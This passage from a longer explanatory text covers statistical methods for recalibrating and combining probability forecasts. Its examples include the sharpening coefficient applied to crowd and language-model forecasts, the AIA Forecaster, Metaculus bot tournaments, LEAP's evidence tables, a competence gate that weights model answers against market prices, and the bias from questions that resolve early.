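The overfitted hospital models needed a multiplier below 1. Crowd averages have the opposite fault, so d is usually above 1.

### Estimating d by maximum likelihood

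*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) estimated the coefficient from a tournament in which more than 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical events. The model treats each person's log-odds as the true log-odds shrunk by a common factor, plus random error. Averaging the log-odds removes much of the error, and multiplying the average by the coefficient d undoes the shrinkage.

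To estimate d, they needed the outcomes. With y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not, the likelihood is highest where

Σ h·(y − p) = 0.

This is the slope equation from the delivery example, with the crowd's log-odds in place of novelty. It has a simple solution if every forecast is either 70% or 30%. Let s be the share of questions on which the likelier side happened. Then

d = ln(s/(1 − s))/0.847.

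If the crowd is on the right side in 21 of 30 questions, s is 70% and d is 1, so the forecasts need no correction. With 24 right, d is 1.64, and with 25 right it is 1.90, so a single question moves the estimate by about 0.25.

Satopää and colleagues report that their formula beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, it had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and some more elaborate methods, even though the real forecasts did not follow the distribution that the model assumes. The organiser has to decide how to handle answers of 0% or 100%, because a single one makes the average log-odds infinite.

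### How many outcomes pin it down

However many people take part, a tournament with 69 questions has only 69 outcomes. Each one adds h²·p·(1 − p) to the curvature of the log-likelihood. When every forecast is 70% or 30% and d is 1.73, that is

0.718 × 0.813 × 0.187 = 0.109

per question, so the standard error of d is 1/√(0.109·n), or about 3.03/√n. For 69 questions it is 0.36.

| Outcomes | Standard error of d | 95% range around 1.73 |
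|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.65 to 2.81 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 1.39 to 2.07 |
| 1,610 | 0.08 | 1.58 to 1.88 |

Thirty outcomes are too few to distinguish a d of 1.73 from 1 (no correction) or from 2.27, which seemed to suit one AI system's forecasts. The crowd would be right on about 21 questions if d were 1, 24 if it were 1.73 and 26 if it were 2.27, and chance easily produces differences of that size. With 300 outcomes, the expected numbers are 210, 244 and 262, which differ enough to rule out 1 and 2.27, but 1.5 and 2 remain plausible. With 1,610 outcomes, we can also rule out 1.5 and 2, but not 1.65 or 1.8.

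Real forecasts are not all at 70% or 30%. A forecast of 55% gives about a tenth as much information about d as one of 70%, because the correction barely changes it. A forecast of 80% gives about a third more than one of 70%.

The outcomes also have to be independent. The figure of 1,610 is the number of forecasts in a benchmark that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built in *AIA Forecaster*. It has forecasts at five dates for each of 322 prediction markets, where people bet on events. The five forecasts for a market share one outcome, so if they are about the same, the effective sample size is 322 and the standard error is 0.17, not 0.08.

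### Where the square root of 3 comes from

An organiser who has no outcomes yet must use a value of d from elsewhere or derive one from theory. Neyman and Roughgarden derived the factor that gives the best guarantee in the worst case. They measure how much a combined forecast reduces the squared error compared with forecasting the prior (the average before anyone has information). They then express this as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' information would achieve.

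They assume, roughly, that each expert's information is worth less the more the others have already revealed. With five experts, plain averaging guarantees at least 34% of the possible reduction, and multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a well-chosen factor guarantees at least 41%. The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

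A factor chosen for such a guarantee protects against bad cases but may not be close to the best value for any particular crowd. In one example, the organiser doesn't know whether the experts all have the same information or entirely separate information. With ten experts, the best factor is 1 in the first situation and 10 in the second. The best compromise is 1.82, which achieves only a third of the possible reduction in either situation.

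The factor multiplies the distance between the average and the prior on the ordinary probability scale, whereas d multiplies the log-odds, which measure distance from 50%. When the prior is 50%, the results are similar. An average of 70% becomes 85% with the factor and 81% with d. But suppose the prior is 10%, because events of this kind happen 10% of the time, and the crowd's average is 30%. The crowd has found reasons to think this event is unusually likely, so the factor moves the forecast further from the prior, to 45%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 lowers it to 19%.

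Peker and Wilkening also warn, in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs* (2024), that pushing forecasts away from 50% can cause problems when the forecasters share a biased prior. For a forecaster who multiplies log-odds, 1.73 is a hand-set value derived for a related problem.

### The AIA Forecaster: fixed against fitted

The AIA Forecaster comes from AIA Labs at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model each search the news and give a probability. A supervising language model then looks up facts on which the ten disagree and can revise the forecast. The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3.

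Alur and colleagues added this step because language models hedge. In one example, the model estimated a 98% chance that a swimming record would stand for another month, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknown risks. They suspect the hedging comes from training on human ratings, and found that changing the instructions did little to reduce it.

They compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For the column headed "same benchmark", they fitted each correction to all the questions except one, scored it on that one, and repeated this for every question. For the last column, they fitted each correction to a separate question set published by Halawi and colleagues. The table gives the Brier scores.

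| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the log-odds (Platt scaling) | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Any rising curve (isotonic regression) | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (linear regression) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Without correction, the score was 0.1140. The fixed value achieved over 90% of the improvement from fitting on the same benchmark, while the value fitted on other questions achieved only about half. Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, lost almost all its advantage when the questions changed. Some of the improvement over 0.1140 may come from the supervisor, since 0.1076 is also the complete system's score and the supervisor alone lowered the score to 0.1125.

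The best multiplier for the AIA Forecaster on this benchmark was 2.27, but Alur and colleagues kept √3 (about 1.73) to avoid overfitting to the benchmark. Sampling noise alone was a weak reason to keep √3. If every forecast were 70% or 30% and the true multiplier were 2.27, fitting the multiplier d would forecast better than keeping 1.73 after about 40 independent questions. If the true multiplier were 1.9, it would take about 350. The better reason is that the next questions may need a different value, and the 0.1104 is an example of what can happen when they do.

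Fitting the coefficient improved the score by only 0.0005, so the choice made little difference here, which makes this another example of Dawes's flat maxima. Sharpening helps forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80% most, and forecasts near 0% or 100% have little to gain.

The theory behind √3 is about experts with different information, but ten copies of one model differ only in what they happen to search for and in random variation, so the theory doesn't explain why √3 worked. The correction probably works mainly by undoing the model's hedging, and the theory doesn't predict a particular number for that.

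### Recalibrating the bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for bots, most of which are language models with search tools. Wilson and Bash report that 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) reports that recalibrating the bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of that year improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, both statistically significant.

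The first figure is more than twice the AIA Forecaster's improvement. Even if Metaculus fitted and scored the correction on the same questions, overfitting would explain little of the improvement, since fitting two numbers on 300 questions would inflate it by only about 0.001. This doesn't mean every bot should use 1.73. Logistic recalibration can also shift forecasts up or down, and it can make them less extreme.

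Other evidence from the same site supports avoiding extreme probabilities. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, 38% kept their probabilities between a set minimum and maximum, and these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. Metaculus suggests that such limits reduce the damage when a bot misreads a question or relies on old news. Sharpening can increase that damage. With d = 1.73, a forecast of 97% becomes 99.8%, which raises the log loss from 3.5 to 6.0 if the event doesn't happen.

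Such mistakes also distort the maximum likelihood estimate of d. In the example of 30 questions with 24 right, d was 1.64. Adding one question on which the bot gave 99% to the wrong outcome lowers the estimate to 0.62, so the correction pulls forecasts towards 50%. With 300 questions and 240 right, the same mistake lowers d only from 1.64 to 1.51. An estimate that minimises the Brier score would hardly move in either case, because a single forecast's squared error can't exceed 1. A forecaster with few outcomes should therefore cap the forecasts before fitting d by maximum likelihood, or at least check how much the estimate depends on one question.

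Correcting only one side's forecasts can also distort comparisons between forecasters. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0999 on 177 questions before correction and 0.0934 after it, where lower is better. The correction moved the system ahead of the human crowd, which scored 0.0952, but nobody had corrected the crowd's forecasts. The result did not replicate on another set of questions. Alur and colleagues made a fairer comparison by correcting both the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The AIA Forecaster with a coefficient of 1.73 still scored better than the superforecasters with their own best coefficient, 1.72.

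### When a coefficient transfers

The standard error of d does not include the uncertainty from changes in the questions or forecasters, and more outcomes from the old setting cannot reduce that uncertainty.

Some estimates have been similar across settings. The coefficient was 1.72 for the superforecasters' median forecasts on questions from 2024, and Baron and colleagues found 1.78 for the median of their more expert group more than ten years earlier. The standard errors are large enough that this may be partly luck, but we would expect it if similar people's forecasts are too cautious by similar amounts. Changing from the median to the mean raised the best value to 2.43 within the same group, so a coefficient should be used only with the averaging method it was estimated for.

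The best value of d depends on the mix of questions, even if the forecasters' habits stay the same. Baron and colleagues expect less need for sharpening where the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, because the forecasters are not missing any information. Suppose every forecast is 70% or 30%, and the best d is 1 for the half of the questions that are irreducibly uncertain and 2.27 for the other half. A single d fitted to all the questions is 1.54. If only a fifth of the next questions are irreducibly uncertain, the best single value for them is 1.94.

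A value of d that corrects one language model's hedging may be wrong for its successor, which was trained differently. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a spring 2026 tournament that scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events between January and May. A bot maker who fits d on one season can therefore estimate it with a standard error of about 0.17 at best, and may have replaced the model before the next season starts.

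A similar problem arises when someone fits d on questions that already have answers and uses it for live forecasts. If a search turns up an article written after the event, the model's cautious forecasts will be right too often and the fitted d will be too high. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information this way. Removing every suspicious response changed their Brier score by only 0.0002, so the effect on their fitted d was probably small.

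A prior can allow for these differences, as it does for differences between nuclear plants. The published values suggest that d commonly varies by about half a point between settings, so a forecaster might use a normal prior centred on 1.73 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example where every forecast is 70% or 30%, that prior has the same weight as 37 outcomes. If a new bot is right on 27 of its first 30 questions, maximum likelihood gives d = 2.59, and adding the prior lowers the estimate to about 2.0. After 300 questions, the data have almost 90% of the weight.

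One d for the whole crowd also assumes that everyone needs the same correction. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, instead gave each level of self-rated expertise its own multiplier, using forecasts from 2,365 people on 166 events. They did not give each person a separate multiplier because most people had given only one forecast per question.

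## AI forecasting systems: separate weights for separate sources

A single multiplier corrects a finished forecast regardless of its sources. AI forecasting systems combine news articles, market prices and the answers of several language models, and could give each its own weight. Estimating each extra weight requires more outcomes, so designers either set the weights in advance or fit them and limit the fitted weights' influence while there are few outcomes.

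### Evidence weights from a fixed table

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the weights in advance. Its system shows a language model one piece of evidence at a time. The model labels what that item implies, for example "strong support" for an option, without seeing the other evidence or giving a forecast. A fixed table turns the labels into numbers, and Bayes' rule combines the numbers with a prior. If the question has a numerical history, such as a share price, the prior comes from that history. Otherwise the model supplies a prior from general knowledge before it reads any evidence.

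For questions on which several options can be true, LEAP adds up the evidence for each option on the log-odds scale:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = prior log-odds + η·Σ w·e.

Here e is 1.735 for strong support and −1.735 for strong opposition. The value 1.735 is ln(0.85/0.15), which corresponds to evidence that turns up 85% of the time when the option is true and 15% when it is false. The weight w ranges from 0.05 to 1.5 depending on the kind of evidence, and η, which scales all the evidence, equals 1. With w = 1, one item of strong support raises a prior of 20% to 59%, and a second raises it to 89%.

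Like AuditForecast, LEAP has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The language model therefore also identifies the source behind each item, and LEAP keeps only one item per source. Without this step, the Brier score on 60 test questions rose from 0.206 to 0.230.

For numerical questions, the table gives each reported value a standard deviation as a share of its size. This starts at 8% for a direct measurement of the target, 18% for a related quantity and 45% for background information. It is then multiplied by a factor for each of several other labels, such as 0.85 for strong evidence and 1.20 for weak, or 0.80 for a direct measurement from the past week and 1.25 for one more than a month old. The result can't fall below 3%. A precise, reliable and recent report reaches that minimum, while a weak report on a related quantity from a poor source ends up at about 30%, so precision weighting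 gives the better report about a hundred times as much weight.

Chen and colleagues give the example of forecasting the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. The last seven daily highs gave a prior of $250.74 with a standard deviation of $7.52. The two pieces of evidence that mattered were the previous day's high of $250.74 and a recent opening price of $247.65, each with a standard deviation of about 5%, or $12.50. The combined forecast was $250.16 with a standard deviation of $5.70. The actual high was $249.41.

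When the same language model read all the evidence together and answered directly, it forecast $249.00. Its 80% range was $8 wide and contained the answer, while LEAP's range was almost $15 wide. Apple's daily high usually changes by much less than 5% from day to day, so the hand-set 5% was too cautious here. LEAP also appears to have used the previous day's high twice, once in the prior and once as evidence.

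### What it would take to fit the table

The numerical part of the table contains about two dozen hand-set values. To fit them, a forecaster would need numerical questions with known answers and the labels the model gave each piece of evidence at the time. For a single category of evidence, the maximum likelihood estimate of the standard deviation is the root mean square of the errors, each divided by the reported value.

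The logarithm of the ratio between two categories' standard deviations has a standard error of about 1/√n when each category has n independent errors. The table's starting values for direct measurements and background information differ by a factor of more than five, and five cases of each would usually be enough to confirm a gap that large. Distinguishing a factor of 0.85 from 1 takes about 150 cases in each category. Reports on the same question share an answer, so they don't count as independent cases.

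LEAP's test set had 347 questions, only 52 of them numerical. That many outcomes could correct a few of the coarse values but not the whole table. Chen and colleagues fixed the constants before the final evaluation and did not tune them to individual questions or models, which was sensible with so few outcomes.

The weight for strong support is easier to fit because it is a single coefficient in a logistic model. If the prior is 50% and each question has one strong item, 100 outcomes give a standard error of 0.28. A true weight of 1.735 could then be estimated as low as about 1.2 or as high as about 2.3, which would give forecasts of 77% and 91%.

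A forecaster with fewer outcomes could fit only η. It resembles the sharpening coefficient for crowd forecasts, but multiplies only the evidence, not the prior. On their 60 questions, Chen and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.217 at η = 0.5, 0.206 at η = 1 and 0.214 at η = 2. Asking the model directly gave 0.269. Halving or doubling every evidence weight therefore changed the score much less than using the table did.

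The prior mattered more, since without it LEAP scored 0.281, slightly worse than asking the model directly. Across the full test set, LEAP improved accuracy with all five language models tested and improved the Brier score with three. More than half of the 347 questions came from tests of web research and had fixed answers, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting. On the forecasting questions within the smaller set, the Brier score fell from 0.284 to 0.214.

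Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found the opposite for a similar method. He asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. He then added the logarithms of the ratios between the two ratings to the prior log-odds. On 80 questions, this worked best when he multiplied the logarithms by 0.35, which gave a Brier score of 0.117. The score was 0.088 when the language model revised its own probability after each search, and 0.136 for the prior alone.

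Murphy chose the 0.35 on the same 80 questions, so the method would probably do a little worse on new ones. Such a small multiplier suggests that the ratings counted overlapping evidence several times. When each rating was made without considering what earlier searches had found, the best multiplier was only 0.05. LEAP keeps one item per source, which may explain why its evidence could be used without scaling it down, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same questions.

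### The competence gate

A system can also learn its weights from outcomes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, start from an existing forecast, such as a market price, and ask how far a language model's answer should move it. They call their method a competence gate.

Suppose a market gives a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut and a language model gives 55%. With g for the market's forecast and f for the model's, the combined forecast is

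g + λ·(f − g).

At λ = 0 the model has no influence, and at λ = 1 it replaces the market. The value of λ with the lowest average squared error on past questions is

λ = average of (f − g)(y − g) / average of (f − g)²,

where y is the outcome (1 or 0). If the market had said 70% and the model 55% on 100 past questions, and 67 of the events had happened, λ would be 0.2. With 66 events it would be 0.27, so a single outcome moves the weight noticeably.

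The gate extends this to four language models at once. It has five weights, one for the existing forecast and one for each model, and they must add up to 1, which leaves four numbers to fit. For each new question it goes through these steps:

1. It collects the earlier questions whose outcomes were already known when the new forecast was due.
2. If there are fewer than 150 of them, it returns the existing forecast unchanged.
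3. It fits one set of *global* weights to all of them by least squares, with a small ridge penalty.
4. It fits another set to the questions from the same source as the new one, such as a particular prediction market.
5. It mixes the two sets, giving the source's own weights a share of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of known outcomes from that source.
6. It applies the mixed weights, cuts off any result below 0 or above 1, and recalibrates the forecast with a rising curve once it has 150 earlier forecasts of its own to fit the curve to.

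The table shows the mixing step for the interest-rate example, assuming a global λ of 0.10 and a λ of 0.30 for this market alone.

| Known outcomes from this market | Share for its own weights | λ used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 68.5% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 68.0% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 67.0% |
| 450 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 65.8% |

A new source therefore starts with weights learned from the other sources, much as a nuclear plant can start with a prior built from similar plants.

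The number 50 is itself set by hand. The share n/(n + 50) has the same form as the weight on the data in the aftershock forecasts, where the constant was the variance of an estimate from a single outcome divided by the variance of the true value across cases. If the model and the market typically differ by about 0.17 and the average squared error is 0.075, the standard error of λ is about 1.6/√n. A constant of 50 is then right if the true λ varies between sources with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the sources were more alike, the constant should be larger.

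Tiwari and colleagues tried constants from 10 to 200 with different ridge penalties, and the best combination improved the Brier score by only 0.0001.

The threshold of 150 also looks reasonable. Fitting four numbers by least squares on n outcomes adds roughly 4 × 0.075/n to the Brier score of a new forecast. The researchers measured a gain of 0.0015 from combining forecasts alone, which this added error would cancel at about 200 outcomes, and a gain of 0.0025 from the whole gate, which it would cancel at about 120.

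### Results, and a comparison with maximum likelihood

Tiwari and colleagues replayed 4,974 resolved questions in date order. The existing forecasts came from two prediction markets, two sets of crowd forecasts and five sources of statistical data. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first recalibrated these forecasts on past outcomes, which gave them a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model on its own scored 0.0946, about 25% worse. The gate scored 0.0732, which was 3.35% better than the recalibrated forecasts, with a 95% range of 1.8% to 4.9%.

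The global weights account for somewhat more than half of that gain. With global weights and the same recalibration, the score was 0.0743, and separate weights for each source lowered it by another 0.0011.

The gain depended heavily on the source:

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast | Gate | 95% range of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
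| Manifold (prediction market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
| FRED (US economic data) | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
| Wikipedia (statistics from its pages) | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.1365 | −0.0011 to 0.0099 |

Polymarket had the most outcomes but gained almost nothing from adding the language models' forecasts, probably because its prices already reflected the information in them. Across the markets and crowds, the models' total weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. Showing the models the existing forecast before they answered roughly halved the gain from combining the two, as their answers moved closer to it.

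The gate minimises squared error, so its weights are not maximum likelihood estimates. Tiwari and colleagues also tested more flexible methods that use the likelihood. One is a logistic regression on the log-odds of all five forecasts, their differences and the time left until the question closes, with a separate intercept for each source. Another also gives each source its own slopes, with a penalty that keeps them close to the shared slopes. These methods scored 0.07306 and 0.07308, against 0.07319 for the gate, and chance could easily explain the differences.

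This comparison suggests that the choice between squared error and likelihood makes little difference with thousands of outcomes, though it isn't a clean test because the logistic models also used more information. With few outcomes, the two methods can react very differently to one confident mistake, as the Metaculus example of a 99% forecast showed. Squared error also allows impossible probabilities. About 2% of the gate's raw forecasts were below 0 or above 1, and the cut-off set them to exactly 0 or 1. A wrong forecast of 0 or 1 has infinite log loss, so a forecaster scored on log loss would need a cut-off that keeps forecasts strictly between 0 and 1.

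The researchers held out 1,173 later questions, starting on 26 February 2026, for a final check. The gain was 0.0023, about nine-tenths of the earlier one, but its 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The questions covered 947 events, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed about 1,800 to detect a gain of that size reliably. The check is consistent with the earlier result but does not confirm it.

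The fitted weights are also specific to these language models, whose training data ended by mid-2024 and which answered without searching the web. A newer model with search tools would probably deserve more weight, and refitting the gate to reflect that would require new outcomes.

### A penalised offset for each source

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, uses its sources differently. A language model searches the web in up to ten steps and keeps a running summary with a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The system runs this five times for each question and averages the results. In some tests Murphy then recalibrated the average by maximum likelihood:

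ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·h + b + δₛ.

Here h is the log-odds of the average, a and b are shared by all questions, and δₛ is an offset for source s. He added a penalty of λ·Σδₛ² to the log loss, with λ = 1 (this λ is unrelated to the gate's).

If the log loss is summed over all outcomes, the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each offset with mean zero and standard deviation 0.71. An outcome with forecast p adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the offset. If a source's forecasts are around 20%, and a and b are treated as known, its own n outcomes therefore get a weight of about n/(n + 12.5). Ten outcomes would get 44%, compared with 17% under the gate's n/(n + 50). If the forecasts are around 2%, the weight falls to about n/(n + 102), because a hundred such questions contain only about two events. The gate depends only on the number of questions, so it can shift to a source's own weights too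 early when events are rare.

A separate intercept makes sense for these sources because each source's questions follow a standard form, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. Murphy's reason for the offsets was that the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. Correcting this requires a separate multiplier for each source, which an offset can't replace and which takes more outcomes to estimate.

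The gains were small. Murphy measured them with the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests with the language model Kimi K2.5, ordinary recalibration added 0.7 points when the system could see market prices and 1.5 when it could not. Recalibration with the offsets added 1.0 and 1.8 points. For his main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, he found no clear overall improvement.

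The 791 test outcomes came from only 355 questions, many of which he scored at several dates. When he calibrated each forecast, he left out only that forecast's record, so other records from the same question could influence the fit. The reported gains may therefore be too high.

### Using only outcomes known at the time

Murphy's calibration test also used outcomes that nobody could have known when the forecast was due. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) state the rule that a forecast may use only information available before the decision. They distinguish two ways of breaking it. In *feature leakage*, the inputs contain later information, such as a web page updated after the event. In *parametric leakage*, the language model's training data already contained the answer.

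The same rule applies to fitted weights. If a question opens in March and resolves in December, its outcome can't help set the weights for a June forecast. The gate enforces this by recording when each outcome became available and refitting the weights in date order. It also fits its final recalibration curve to the forecasts it would have made at the time, not to forecasts recomputed with later weights. The recomputed forecasts would look more accurate than the originals, so the curve would correct too little.

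To limit parametric leakage, Tiwari and colleagues used only questions whose forecast date was at least 31 days after the model's training data ended. Murphy filtered search results by date and had a second language model check the 1,377 remaining results. It flagged 21 of them (1.5%) as containing later information.

### Questions that resolve early

Using only known outcomes also creates a bias, because the outcomes known first are not typical. For example, "Will the two countries sign a treaty this year?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until the year ends.

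Suppose a forecaster opens 100 one-year questions like this, and 20 of the events will happen, evenly spread over the year. After three months, 5 questions have resolved yes and none have resolved no. A model fitted only to the resolved questions gives such events a probability of 100%. In a logistic model the intercept goes to infinity, which is another case of separation. Counting the 95 open questions as no gives 5%, which is also wrong because the true rate is 20%.

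The forecaster can instead count how long each question has survived. If events happen at a constant yearly rate r, a question that resolves yes after t years contributes r·e^(−r·t) to the likelihood, and one that is still open after t years contributes e^(−r·t). The log-likelihood is

(number of events) × ln r − r × (total time the questions have been open),

which is largest when r equals the number of events divided by the total time. The 95 open questions have each been open for a quarter of a year, and the 5 resolved ones were open for an eighth of a year on average, which makes 24.4 question-years. The rate is therefore 5/24.4 = 0.205 per year, and the chance that an event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.205), or about 19%.

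| Months elapsed | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Yes, as a share of resolved | Yes, if open questions count as no | Estimate from survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 15 | 0 | 100% | 15% | 19.4% |
| 12 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% | 19.9% |

The estimate is slightly low because a constant rate would produce a few more events early in the year than an even spread does. It is also imprecise because it is based on only five events, and its 95% range is about 8% to 39%.

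The same idea works for recalibrating forecasts. A forecast of p for the whole period corresponds to a total risk of −ln(1 − p). The number of events the forecasts imply so far is the sum of each question's total risk times the fraction of its period that it was open. If the forecaster had given all 100 questions 10%, that number would be 2.6 after three months. Five events have happened, so the risks should be multiplied by 1.95, which raises a forecast of 10% to 18.5%. USGS uses the same ratio of observed to expected events to update aftershock productivity.

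The method depends on an assumption about when events occur. If three-quarters of them came in the last three months of the year, as might happen with legislation that has a December deadline, the estimate after three months would be only 6% or 7%.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, recommends the simpler remedy of using only questions whose scheduled closing date has passed, including those that resolved early. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. The forecaster's probabilities appeared too low when some closing dates were still in the future, but this apparent error disappeared once all the dates had passed.

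Lehmann also looked at 2,018 resolved questions on Metaculus. Only 35 of them (1.7%) had closing dates after he collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of yes outcomes for a given forecast by about 1.5 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this effect in its published track record.

The gate's rule requires only that an outcome be known, so early yes outcomes can enter its history while similar questions are still open. That would favour whichever source gives higher probabilities and push the recalibration curve upwards. Also requiring that the closing date has passed would prevent this, but a system with only one-year questions would wait a year for the first of its 150 outcomes. Questions with a fixed date, such as whether a share price will be higher on 1 March, don't have this problem.

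The bias reverses for questions that can resolve early only as no, such as "Will the minister stay in office all year?" A model fitted to the questions resolved so far would predict that ministers never stay.

Early resolution can also change the forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a player who leads a best-of-three series by one game to nil. If the players are evenly matched, the leader has a 75% chance of winning the series. If the leader wins the next game, the series ends and the forecaster is scored immediately. A forecaster who values that score 10% more than one that arrives a game later does best under the Brier score by reporting 76%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in forecasting tournament data that people adjust their forecasts this way.

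Crowd forecasts of events that could happen at any time may therefore be too high before any system combines them, and leaving out the early outcomes doesn't correct this bias. An offset for the crowd, fitted to questions whose closing dates have passed, could correct some of it, provided the crowd's questions can resolve early in only one direction.
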